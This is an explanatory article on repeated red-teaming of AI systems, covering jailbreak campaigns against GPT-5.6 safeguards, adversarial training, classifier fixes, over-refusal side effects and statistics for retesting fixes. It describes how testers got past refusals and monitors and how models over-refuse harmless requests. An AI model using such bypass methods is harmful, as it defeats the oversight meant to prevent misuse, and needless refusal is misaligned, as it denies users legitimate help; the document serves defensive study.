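# Red-teaming an AI system that is fixed between testing rounds

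## What happens when testing and fixing alternate

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before someone with worse intentions does. With an AI system, the attackers may be the developer's own staff, a hired firm, a government institute or another AI model. They look for behaviour the developer has ruled out, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. They report what they find, the developer changes the system, and the attackers try again. Developers often repeat this cycle several times before a release and continue it afterwards.

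Finding fewer problems in each round of testing does not necessarily mean that fewer are left. The process resembles ordinary software repair, and people tend to read its results the same way, but each fix changes the system under test and each round teaches the attackers something about it. Two counts taken a month apart therefore come from different systems and from attackers who know different amounts.

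### One turn of the cycle

Attackers rarely face a model alone. The *target system* is everything the tester faces: the model and its instructions, filters, monitors, tools and account rules. Changing any of these changes what an attacker faces. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), published with the models Sol, Terra and Luna, describes a typical example. OpenAI trained the models themselves to refuse. In Sol and Terra, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer partway through. A fast classifier picks out conversations on sensitive topics and passes them to a second model, which decides whether to block. OpenAI may suspend accounts that trip these monitors too often.

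A *version* is the target system as it stands between two fixes. A new filter rule makes a new version even if the model is unchanged. Product names don't reliably identify versions. In August 2026, OpenAI put new models named GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding product Codex and its ChatGPT Work service kept the July models of the same names. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, distinguishes them by month.

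During a *round*, testers work for a period against one version of the system, which ideally nobody alters until they have finished. A *probe* is an attempt to make the system do something it should not, and a *finding* is a successful probe that someone reports. A *weakness* is an underlying flaw behind one or more findings. For example, if a filter reads only English, prohibited requests in ten other languages may all get past it, and the testers will have ten findings. Whether those findings amount to one weakness or several is a judgement on which careful analysts may differ.

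A *fix* is any change the developer makes in response to a finding, from adding a filter rule to retraining the model. It turns version 1 into version 2, which the testers then test. Fixes can also cause *over-refusal*, the blocking of legitimate requests. OpenAI estimates that its cyber safeguards for Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards also interfere with harmless users, and it lets those users retry on a less capable model.

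Testers usually compute an *attack success rate*, the share of probes from a stated set that succeed against a stated version. The percentage means very little unless both the set and the version are given. The set may be a *static attack set*, a fixed list of probes that testers replay unchanged against each version. This allows a fair comparison between versions but tries only old ideas. An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker develops against the current version, using its responses. Developers also keep a *regression suite*, a collection of past attacks that they rerun to check whether old weaknesses have returned. Some also bring in a *held-out team*, attackers whose earlier findings were not used to build the fixes under test.

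The person in charge wants to know the coverage and the residual risk, but a count of findings doesn't directly measure either. *Coverage* is how much of what could go wrong the testing has already reached. *Residual risk* is how likely and how severe failures in use still are after the fixes.

The practice comes from computer security, where contests had teams write software, attack other teams' software and then repair their own. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, applied the idea to conversation at Facebook. They trained a classifier to detect offensive messages, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would classify as safe, and retrained it on the ones that got through. They did this for three rounds of 1,000 messages each. Microsoft used a similar routine on Phi-3, a series of small language models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*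 (2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle of five stages: curating safety data, retraining, running benchmarks, having a red team independent of the trainers test the best candidates, and using the results to decide which vulnerabilities the next retraining should address. After several cycles, the models' harmful responses had fallen by 75% on average, though this was measured on prompts from the same red team whose reports had guided the retraining. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how an American and a British government body have since each evaluated several iterations of Anthropic's defences.

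### Two kinds of adaptation

Attackers adapt within a round. They use the response to each probe to alter the next, so later probes are better informed than early ones. Dinan and colleagues let workers earn up to five points in a session and gave them two tries at each, so that they could learn from the classifier's output on the first try.

The developer adapts by changing the system between rounds. In the Facebook experiment, the developers retrained the classifier on the attacks from all the earlier rounds. This worked, and the workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of five in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The workers also changed their messages, replacing what the classifier had learned to catch with subtler wording. The share of messages that contained a listed obscenity dropped from 2.6% to 1.2%, while the share with the word "not" rose from 5.8%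 to 9.8%.

The researchers then changed the task so that workers wrote a reply within a conversation instead of an isolated message. The workers' average score rose back to 2.89, even though the classifier had been retrained once more since it held them to 1.6. A reply can be harmless by itself but offensive as an answer to what came before, and the classifier had been retrained only on isolated messages. The decline over three rounds was a real improvement against one form of attack, but because of the problem of coverage, it was little evidence of how the classifier would handle a form nobody had yet tried.

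To keep the two kinds of adaptation apart, developers have to leave the version unchanged for the whole round. Any rise in success during the round must then come from the attackers or from luck. Many developers make changes mid-round anyway, because it is hard to leave a known hole open for the sake of a clean measurement. OpenAI changed GPT-5.6's safeguards while outside teams were still testing them. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had several checkpoints of the Sol model during its assessment, and its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents results on one that SecureBio understood to be the representative launch candidate. When the system changes during testing, a report that a method "worked" needs to give the date and the checkpoint.

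Attackers also carry what they learn from one round to the next, and from one product to the next. OpenAI counts this as an advantage of hiring the same teams repeatedly, since they already know its policies and safeguards and build up techniques over time. But it makes the number of findings harder to interpret. By the third round, the system has had more fixes, which pushes the count down, while the team has had more practice, which pushes it up.

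### The GPT-5.6 test record

The GPT-5.6 card contains one of the fuller public accounts of this cycle on a large commercial system. OpenAI rated all three models "High" for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical capability, the level at which it requires special safeguards under its own risk framework. It aimed most of its safeguard testing at universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt or method that gets a model to give help its developer prohibits, and a *universal jailbreak* works across many different requests without being redesigned for each. OpenAI concentrated on these because a serious cyber operation takes a model dozens to hundreds of turns. A universal jailbreak saves an attacker from needing a new jailbreak at every turn, which would rapidly increase the effort required and make the model's work worse.

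In the first line of testing, OpenAI ran several kinds of automated search for universal jailbreaks, including optimisation and reinforcement learning. The searches used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or about 80 years on a single chip. OpenAI then tried the jailbreaks on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and measured the share of tasks an attacker could complete with the model while getting past every safeguard over hundreds of tool calls. The best attack in the first internal campaign succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI used that result to strengthen the system, the same attack succeeded on 0%.

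Four private red-teaming organisations worked alongside this, with access from 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the card appeared. They combined human experts with automated methods. An attack counted as universal only if it produced prohibited output on multiple test requests. OpenAI then tried the candidate attacks on longer tasks, which it regarded as the more serious evidence. The testers saw much that customers don't, including the monitor's written reasoning and the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI says it mitigated all findings from these teams before launch.

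The third group was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for such work: to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. AISI had been testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since GPT-5, in a collaboration that OpenAI describes as continuous and not tied to any one launch. For GPT-5.6, they went through several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system in response. AISI had grey-box access, meaning it could see some of the system's internals but not all. It could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies that the monitor enforces, and live classifier labels.

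In every round up to the launch, AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often needing only hours to develop one. Some let the model work autonomously for long stretches on finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits for them, and did not appear to reduce its skill on public offensive-security benchmarks. OpenAI says that by launch it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, a more guarded phrase than the one it used for the private teams. According to the card, AISI expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

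All of this is OpenAI's account. AISI's list of blog posts, which runs to late October 2026, includes nothing on the GPT-5.6 safeguard rounds, so the source for the institute's expectation is OpenAI. That expectation fits what happened with the previous model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration issue in the deployed version prevented AISI from verifying how well the final configuration held up.

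### What the fall to 0% shows

OpenAI reports that with the blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore barely reduced the model's capability, and the safeguards caused the drop from 83.0% to 10.0%. They were already stopping about seven in eight of the tasks that the jailbroken model could do, and the later mitigations stopped the rest, bringing the figure to 0%. The best attack found in a very large search no longer works on this benchmark, which is a useful improvement.

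The 0% is still the success rate of a static attack. OpenAI found the attack against one version, strengthened the safeguards with that attack in view, and measured the same attack again. An adaptive attacker would use the new refusals to guide a further search. A useful comparison would be the success rate of the best attack from a second search, of similar size, against the strengthened version, but OpenAI doesn't report one. The closest substitute in the card is the AISI record, in which skilled testers returned to an improved system several times and got past its safeguards each time.

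OpenAI's statement and AISI's expectation are therefore compatible. OpenAI was referring to findings that AISI had already reported. AISI was referring to the underlying weaknesses, and was in effect guessing that the fixes had blocked particular attack routes but left neighbouring ones open. If the fixes had removed the underlying flaws, testers should have found nothing in later rounds, or at least taken much longer to find anything.

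The AISI result may overstate the danger. Ordinary attackers haven't read the monitor's policy, get no explanation when the system refuses, and may lose their accounts after enough suspicious attempts. Work that takes an AISI specialist with grey-box access hours could take an outsider weeks. But OpenAI reports no comparison with equally skilled testers who lacked that access, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Also, once one person finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it.

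OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the argument that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, with barriers throughout. It thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model and says it wants to make them slow and expensive to discover. Given that aim, the time to a first jailbreak is a better measure than whether one exists. In a talk summarised in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of AISI reported that this time had risen from ten minutes to seven hours over six months for some models, though his team still broke every system it tried. The GPT-5.6 card says jailbreaks were "often developed within hours" but gives neither the number of rounds nor the time each one took. A reader therefore can't tell whether the last round was any harder for AISI than the first, which a series of rounds ought to show.

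### An invented campaign

Published records seldom give counts for each round, so the running example here is an invented campaign. A developer has testers attack an assistant in three rounds of 1,000 probes each. Nobody changes the system during a round. After each round, the testers group their findings into weaknesses and count those they hadn't found in earlier rounds. The developer then fixes the new ones.

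| Round | Version tested | Probes | New weaknesses | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 1 | 1,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | Version 2 | 1,000 | 12 | 42 |
| 3 | Version 3 | 1,000 | 5 | 47 |

These are counts of new weaknesses, not attack success rates. If 90 of the first 1,000 probes had succeeded and the testers had grouped them into the 30 weaknesses, the attack success rate would be 9%, but the rate of new weaknesses would be 3 per 100 probes. The counts also depend on the grouping. An analyst who considered half of the second round's 12 weaknesses variants of flaws from the first would count only 6, and the decline would look steeper even though the system was the same. The table also doesn't show severity. One universal jailbreak among the last 5 weaknesses could matter more than the other 46 combined.

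The fall from 30 to 12 to 5 weaknesses may mean that the work is nearly done, as a manager would probably conclude. It could also mean that the testers had run out of ideas, or that the fixes blocked the testers' favourite phrasings and left the underlying flaws in place. Once the developer has fixed the last 5 weaknesses, customers receive version 4, and none of the 3,000 probes was run on that version.

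## What a fix changes in the system

After the first round of the invented campaign, the developer has to fix 30 reported weaknesses in version 1 to produce version 2. It can add text for the model to read, put filters around the model, or retrain the model. These options differ in how many responses they change besides the reported ones, so two developers who fix the same findings can end up with very different second versions.

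### Four possible outcomes

In the earlier example, ten foreign-language requests got past an English-only filter. The developer could add those ten messages to a blocklist, but that would block only the reported wording, so a reworded request in any of the ten languages would still get through. Retraining the filter on many languages might close the weakness, but it can also reopen an old one by making the filter worse at something it used to catch, such as misspelled English requests. If most of the foreign-language training examples are attacks, the filter may also start blocking ordinary messages in those languages, which is over-refusal.

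One fix can have several of these outcomes at once. Replaying the ten reported messages won't show which outcomes occurred, because all ten would fail in every case. The table for the invented campaign wouldn't show a reopened weakness either, because the testers count only weaknesses they hadn't found before.

### Instructions and blocklists

The quickest fix is usually a rule that someone writes by hand, based only on the finding. A blocklist entry affects only messages that match it, so it is simple, predictable and easy to evade. An instruction to the model covers more cases, because the model can apply it to wordings its author never saw. It also affects legitimate conversations, since the model reads it every time.

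A fix can become more likely to make a system too cautious as the system improves. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment in repeated automated red-teaming at Meta, placed a warning about unsafe requests before each prompt and trained the model on the resulting safer answers. This helped in the first round, but *MART* then dropped the warning because it no longer improved safety much and could make an already safer model too cautious.

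In *EvoDefense*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had a second model write the instructions. A classifier first separates safe requests from unsafe ones. For each unsafe request, a guard model writes a summary of the task, a list of the risks and guidance on how to respond, which the target model receives in place of the original message. On the small model Qwen-7B-chat, the guard reduced the success rates of five attack methods from 39.7–59.1% to 0.6–8.1%. The model's score on a test of ordinary helpfulness fell from 79.8% to 78.0%, while a rival defence that randomly alters the user's text cut it to 39.8%. The guard requires at least one extra model call for every flagged request.

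Li and colleagues also report results by "round", but each round is another pass over the same request, not a cycle of testing and fixing. In each pass, the guard receives the unsafe answer and rewrites its guidance, while its weights stay the same. Most of the gain comes by the second pass. For one attack method, the success rate fell from 8.1% to 2.8% on the second pass and to 2.2% by the fifth. For another, it stayed at 4.4% on the second pass and rose to 6.6% by the fifth, but that rise, from about 14 to 21 of 320 requests, could easily be chance. The experiment is evidence that a second attempt at a suspicious request is worthwhile, but it doesn't show what happens after a fifth fix.

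### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A classifier learns from labelled examples of what to block and what to allow, and a finding supplies only one example. To produce more, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model write many variants of each observed jailbreak, then trained an input classifier on them. The fix worked well beyond the reported wording. Given one example of each attack strategy, their best method cut the success of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240. It was less effective against attacks that departed from the observed strategies, cutting their success by a factor of more than 15.

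Li and colleagues ran a similar test, training their classifier on two attack methods and then retraining it with a third, called TAP, in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target's replies. On attacks prepared for Qwen-7B-chat, the share of TAP prompts that the classifier wrongly passed as safe fell from 15.3% to 0.9%. The share for PAIR, a related method that also uses repeated rewriting, fell from 14.7% to 1.3%, although PAIR was not in the training data. The retraining seems to have fixed a weakness that both methods exploited.

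The same retraining slightly weakened the classifier against GCG, an older method that adds a computer-generated string of characters to a request. The share of GCG prompts it missed rose from 0.0% to 0.6%, or about two of 320. The number is tiny, but the share also rose to 0.6% on the other three open models. The comparison includes no harmless requests, so the effect on over-refusal is unknown.

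An output classifier reads the model's answer instead of the request, so disguising the request does less to defeat it. The developer needs labelled answers to train one. The system must also either hold back the answer until the classifier has read it or cut the answer off partway through.

Adding a filter can also undo protection the model already had. Li and colleagues report that one attack succeeded on 5.0% of requests against an undefended Llama model and on 34.1% after they added IBProtector, a filter that strips out parts of the user's message. IBProtector might have removed the words that made the model refuse. However, their table shows a similar rise, to 37.8%, for a defence that only inspects finished answers. Such a defence can block answers but can't create harmful ones, so at least some of the rise probably comes from how they measured success.

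### Classifiers on internal activity

As a language model processes text, it computes large arrays of numbers called activations. A developer can record these during labelled harmful and harmless conversations and train a small classifier on them to tell the two apart. GPT-5.6 has such classifiers. Adding one doesn't change the model's answers unless the classifier intervenes.

Such a classifier can recognise a request in a new wording or language if the model represents it in much the same way as the old one. It also takes little extra compute, because the model already computes the activations. But it depends on one particular model, which is a drawback in a repeated campaign. Retraining the model changes the activations, so a developer who fixes a weakness by retraining may make the classifier less accurate without changing the classifier itself. The developer then has to test the classifier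 again, and possibly retrain it on new data, even if no tester has reported a problem with it.

### Retraining the model

In refusal fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful prompts with the answers it wants and adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more likely. The same weights produce every other answer, so this kind of fix can change the most behavior and has the least predictable side effects.

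The most common side effect of a fix is over-refusal. Microsoft's Phi-3 team tested its models on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe prompts that look unsafe. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* reports that Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts and 26.4% of the safe ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% and 12.4%. Microsoft describes this as a well-known trade-off, but its table shows that the severity can vary a lot between models. Meta's Llama 3 refused 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and only 2.4% of the safe ones, better than Phi-3-medium on both counts.

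The effects of retraining depend heavily on what the training data includes besides attacks. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) retrained a small Qwen model on attacks mixed with general instructions and with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The repaired model wrongly refused 10% of XSTest's safe prompts. Without the harmless lookalikes, wrong refusals rose to 19%, while safe responses on one attack benchmark rose only from 97% to 99%. When they left out the general instructions instead, accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 51%.

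The choice of attacks used in a fix also affects how often the system wrongly refuses requests. Liang and colleagues applied one repair procedure to attacks from four generators, and the rate of wrong refusals ranged from 9% to 19%. A team that compares two fixes by attack success alone would miss this difference.

Developers can also protect old behaviour by mixing earlier safety examples into each new training set, a practice called replay. Without replay, the model may start to comply again with attacks it had learned to refuse, because nothing in the new data rewards it for refusing them.

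Many developers fine-tune by reinforcement learning, in which a *reward model* scores the main model's answers and the main model learns to produce answers that score well. If the reward model scores a harmful answer highly, retraining can even reinforce the behaviour that the developer wants to remove. Liang and colleagues therefore tested both models, repaired the reward model first and then used it to retrain the main one. With 2,000 attack samples and both repairs, the main model responded safely to 91% of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. When they repaired only the main model, using 3,000 samples, it responded safely to 86%.

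### Adversarial training

Refusal fine-tuning uses whatever attacks testers have reported. In *adversarial training*, the developer generates new attacks against the current model, trains the model on those that succeed, and repeats. This takes far more computation because every round includes a search for attacks as well as training. Developers hope that varied attacks will teach the model something more general than a list of forbidden prompts.

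A fix is only as general as the attacks used in training. Ge and colleagues trained their model on GCG attacks, which contain odd strings of characters. GCG drew the most harmful answers in the first round but lost its effectiveness after one round of fine-tuning, since the strings are easy to recognise. Training on them did comparatively little to make the model safer when it received harmful requests in ordinary language.

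Google has used adversarial training against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model will read while working for someone else. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes automated attacks that run continuously against successive versions of Gemini. Google turned successful attacks into training examples in which the correct answer ignores the hidden instruction and does what the user asked. Refusing would be wrong because the user made a legitimate request, such as summarising the email. Google reports that the training made Gemini more resistant but not immune, and that simpler defences became much less effective once attackers adapted to them.

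### What repeated training achieves

Ge and colleagues ran four rounds on a target model, a 65-billion-parameter Llama. They started with about 2,400 hand-written prompts and kept some back for evaluation. In each round, an attacking model wrote variations on prompts that had worked before, and reward models scored the target's answers for safety and helpfulness. The successful attacks became training data for the attacker, and the safe, helpful answers became training data for the target. On the held-back prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 31.4% to 4.8%.

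The share of answers that human judges rated unsafe fell by just over half, from 17.2% to 8.0%, compared with an 85% fall in the reward model's ratings. The reward model had also chosen the training answers, so the target had probably learned some of the reward model's particular preferences along with safer behaviour. The target's helpfulness scores were 3–4% lower after the fourth round than after the first.

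In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the method to conversations of up to five turns, in which an attacker can hide a harmful aim by approaching it gradually. They retrained attacker and target together three times, using 600 attack goals and 1,000 harmless prompts in each round. They then ran the final attacker against every version of the target, so that any change in its success rate was due to the target. On the small model Zephyr, that rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5%. Two multi-turn attack methods not used in training also became less effective, so the fixes generalised beyond the attacker that prompted them.

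| Attacks used for measurement | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues: held-back prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Ge and colleagues: newly generated prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |
| Guo and colleagues: final attacker, on Zephyr | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% | – |
| Guo and colleagues: RedQueen, an unseen method | 57.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% | 19.5% | – |
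| Guo and colleagues: ActorAttack, an unseen method | 43.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% | 12.5% | – |

In the rows with a fixed set or method of attack, the first round brings the largest gain, and each later round adds less. In Ge and colleagues' experiment, success on the held-back prompts fell by a third in the second round, but success on the newly generated prompts rose slightly because the attacker was improving too.

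Guo and colleagues report contradictory results on over-refusal. Their table shows Zephyr's rate of wrong refusals falling from 28.3% to 23.1%, but their text reports a 5.62% increase in the "over-denial rate". Their method used about a fifth more tokens in total than training on the last turn alone. The training itself used fewer (1,176 against 1,792), but generating alternative continuations of the conversations used another 982.

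Liang and colleagues got their largest gain from a single repair. Their attacking model assembled prompts from lists of topics, personas, goals and tactics, favouring combinations that had worked before. In the first round, 63.5% of its samples exposed a failure in the original system, compared with 4.3% in a second round after one repair. One full pass took about 13 hours on eight A100 chips, and nine of those hours were spent finding attacks.

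The 4.3% comes from fresh prompts, so it is stronger evidence than a replay of the old ones. But the framework covers only single-message attacks built from its own lists, and its designers acknowledge that it wasn't meant to stop methods such as GCG. After examining the remaining failures, they judged many to be ambiguous cases, where a helpful answer is hard to distinguish from a harmful one. They argue that eliminating these failures would sharply increase over-refusal, which is plausible, but they didn't run a second repair to test this.

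### Letting side effects stop the cycle

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for side effects before accepting a fix. In each round, three automated methods attack the current model. The system then trains candidate models with several recipes, which vary the attacks, the training method and the share of replayed or general examples. A candidate becomes the next version only if it is safer than the current version on a validation set, and if its compliance with harmless requests and its ability to follow instructions are each no more than three percentage points below the original model's. The standard set-up tests 50 harmless requests, so a candidate can refuse at most one more than the original model did.

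Measuring each version against the original model is a sensible precaution. If each version only had to stay within three points of the previous one, performance could fall by nearly nine points over three rounds without any fix failing the test.

In one recorded search, a short trial on a Qwen model brought the success rate of an attack called H-CoT down to 16%. The system then trained the model on about four times as many examples, and the attack's success rate rose to 26%, while instruction-following fell from the original 98% to 92%. The system rejected that candidate but continued training from it by reinforcement learning. After 20 steps, H-CoT succeeded on 4% of requests and instruction-following had recovered to 96%, so the system accepted this version. By step 50, the attack's success rate had risen again to 8%. The trial and the larger run differed in more than the amount of data,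 so these results don't show that the extra data made the model worse. But because results can change this much after a trial, developers need to test the finished version too.

Zheng and colleagues ran the process on four models. It accepted one round of changes for one model, two for two others and three for the fourth, after which no candidate passed. The average success rate of X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack that they had kept out of the training, fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. This is better evidence of a general improvement than the results on familiar attacks, because the fixes couldn't simply have been fitted to X-Teaming's methods.

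The side effects varied by model. Two models complied with more harmless requests than before, while the other two each dropped 2.8 points on that measure. Ministral, the weakest at the start, also lost about five points on a test of scientific reasoning.

These figures warrant caution. Each comes from a single run, and some of the validation requests also appear in the final tests of H-CoT, over-refusal and instruction-following. The judge scores answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a successful attack, although a 4 already means that the answer contains explicitly prohibited content. Liang and colleagues count any answer as unsafe unless their judge rates it completely safe, so percentages from the two experiments aren't comparable.

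### Why gains can stall

Zheng and colleagues' process stopped when it no longer made measurable progress, but X-Teaming still succeeded on 17% to 43% of its targets, depending on the model. The process may have stopped because its validation set had become too easy. When fewer than 5% of the usual validation attacks succeed, it measures improvement on 50 H-CoT requests instead. None of the H-CoT attacks succeeded against the final DeepSeek version, so the acceptance test could not detect any further improvement.

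Ge and colleagues stopped at the fourth round because only about 10% of the attacker's new attacks succeeded, which left too few useful training examples for another round. They suggested adding human testers or other attack methods. The shortage came partly from the attacker's own limits, so it was weak evidence about how many failures a different attacker could find.

Progress can stall even when failures are plentiful. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies a mathematical model of the cycle. In the model, a developer trains a classifier on some data, people collect inputs that it gets wrong, and the developer adds these to the data and trains again. Whatever mixture of data the classifier is trained on, it may still get a small share, ε, of that mixture wrong.

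In this model, the first few rounds help a great deal. If ε is 1%, the first version fails on up to 1 in 100 inputs. Later versions train on those failures and get most of them right, though they may fail on other inputs. A majority vote of three versions is wrong only on inputs where at least two of them fail. That share is on the order of ε², or around 1 in 10,000, up to a constant factor.

After three rounds, further progress is no longer guaranteed. A small pocket of unusual inputs might make up 1 in 10,000 of the total. If each version fails on about 1 in 100 inputs, including the whole pocket, the pocket accounts for only about 1 in 100 of the failures that people collect. A training method that is allowed to get 1% of those failures wrong can leave the whole pocket unfixed and still meet its target. The same can happen in each later round. Voting doesn't help, because every version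 fails on the pocket.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt show that disagreement among the people labelling the data makes the problem worse. They also show that nesting whole sequences of rounds inside a larger sequence can guarantee more progress, but makes the design considerably more complex.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so a campaign won't necessarily stall after three rounds. It also assumes that people collect failures in proportion to how often they occur. Skilled testers can do better by concentrating on a suspicious group of inputs once they notice it, and the developer can give those examples extra weight in training. But attackers can concentrate on the same inputs, so a failure may matter a great deal even if it affects only 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests.

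The longest experiment of this kind had a more hopeful result. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2022) trained a model to decide whether a statement follows from a passage of text. Over 20 rounds, people wrote examples to fool the current model, and the researchers retrained it after each round. On a test written by experts, models trained on the resulting data made 26% fewer errors than models trained on examples that people wrote without trying to fool a model. Earlier studies stopped after one to three rounds and often found little benefit outside the adversarial examples themselves.

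The two results are compatible. Wallace and colleagues used a small set of passages, so 20 rounds could cover much of what might go wrong with them. A general-purpose assistant faces a far wider range of requests, and its attackers can change language, format or subject when one approach stops working. A developer whose gains have stalled after three or four rounds may therefore get more from trying a new kind of attack or testing a narrower area than from another round with the same attacker and training method.

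## Checking a fix before the next round

After fixing the 30 weaknesses from round 1, the developer in the invented campaign could retest version 2 before round 2, which takes less work than handing it straight to the testers. Without a retest, the testers would probably spend part of the round rediscovering flaws that the developer only believed it had fixed, and they might not notice if the fixes had made the assistant less useful to ordinary customers. Replaying the original attack isn't enough for the retest, as with the ten foreign-language messages.

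### The retest, step by step

1. Reproduce the finding on the old version several times, and record how often it succeeds. If it never works again, the tester's notes may be incomplete, the first success may have been a rare accident, or someone may have changed the system since. A failure on the new version would then be no evidence that the fix works.
2. Replay the same probe on the new version. If it still succeeds, either the fix doesn't work or the system under test doesn't contain it.
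3. Try close variants, such as the same method with new wording or a different prohibited request. If these succeed, the developer has blocked the reported text and left the weakness open.
4. Try distant variants, which exploit the same weakness by another route. For the English-only filter, these would include messages in languages that nobody had reported. A success means that the developer misjudged the weakness or fixed only part of it. Someone other than the author of the fix should write these variants, because the author will tend to think of the ones it already covers.
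5. Rerun the regression suite. If an old attack works again, the fix has reopened a weakness, perhaps by changing something on which an earlier fix depended.
6. Send legitimate requests to both versions, including some that resemble the attack, and compare how many each refuses. A rise means that ordinary users are paying for the fix. The developer may accept that cost, but should know how large it is.
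7. Confirm that the configuration under test is the one the developer will release. If it isn't, the earlier results describe a system that no customer will use, and the developer has to repeat the tests.

The first two steps need repeated trials because most language models generate text partly at random. If a probe worked on 10% of tries against version 1, it would fail ten times in a row against version 2 about 35% of the time if the fix did nothing. Fifty failures in a row would happen only 0.5% of the time.

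For the last step, the configuration includes the tester's account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. After hundreds of attacks, a red-teamer's account could easily be one of them. A retest from that account would make a fix look stronger than an attacker with a new account would find it.

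### How much a clean retest proves

Suppose that a tester makes n attempts against the new version and all of them fail. Let p be the true success rate of this kind of attack. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean result becomes, so the tester can reject any value of p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

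(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%.

| Clean trials | Highest success rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Replaying the ten foreign-language messages once each therefore shows very little, even if the filter catches all ten. Even one success in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the attack's success rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%.

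Repeating the same prompts gives less assurance than writing new ones. If a tester runs 30 prompts ten times each, the 300 results may be little better than 30 independent trials, because a prompt that fails once will often keep failing. If no failures appear, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1% for 300 independent trials, but in the worst case it is 9.5% for the repeated prompts.

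The limit also applies only to the kind of attack the tester sampled. A tester can use three hundred rewordings of one jailbreak to estimate how often further rewordings would work, but not how often a different jailbreak would. In the *Rapid Response* experiment, the best fix worked far better against attacks similar to the observed ones than against less similar ones. A tester who had tried only the similar ones would have badly overestimated how well the fix worked.

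Testing every fix to this standard would take 9,000 trials in the invented campaign (300 for each of the 30 weaknesses), nine times the number of probes in the first round. Automated replay makes this feasible for many attacks, but a person often has to come up with the distant variants. Even with 300 trials per fix, if all 30 fixes still let through 1% of attacks, we would expect one or two to pass their retests by luck.

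### How a test set wears out

The 3/n rule assumes that the developer didn't use the test prompts to make the fix. But a developer may try several settings of a filter on the same 300 prompts and keep the best one. Suppose that 20 settings each let through 1% of attacks, and that they fail on different prompts. Any one setting has about a 5% chance of blocking all 300 prompts, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63%.

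If the developer chooses all 20 settings in advance, a stricter threshold corrects for this. The problem is harder when the developer looks at each result before designing the next fix. It might see that four prompts got through, add a rule for those four, and test again. After a few repetitions, the success rate on the 300 prompts is 0%, but by then the prompts have become training data, and the rate on new attacks may hardly have changed.

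A holdout is a set of examples kept back for testing. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to reuse a holdout more times before its results become unreliable. Applied to red-teaming, this method would give developers a working set of attack prompts that they could inspect and train on, and a holdout that they never see. They would use a program called Thresholdout to get the attack success rate for each candidate fix.

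The program measures the rate on both sets. If the two rates differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point plus random noise, it returns the rate on the working set. The developers already knew that number, so they learn only that the two rates are close. If the rates differ by more, the fix probably fits the working set too closely, and the program returns the holdout rate with noise added. Each time it does this, it uses up part of a fixed budget, and it stops returning results when the budget runs out.

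Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true rate in the population the holdout came from, even if the developers use each answer to design the next fix. The permitted number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but the number of corrections must grow more slowly than the square of that size. The proof assumes that the holdout is an independent random sample from one fixed population.

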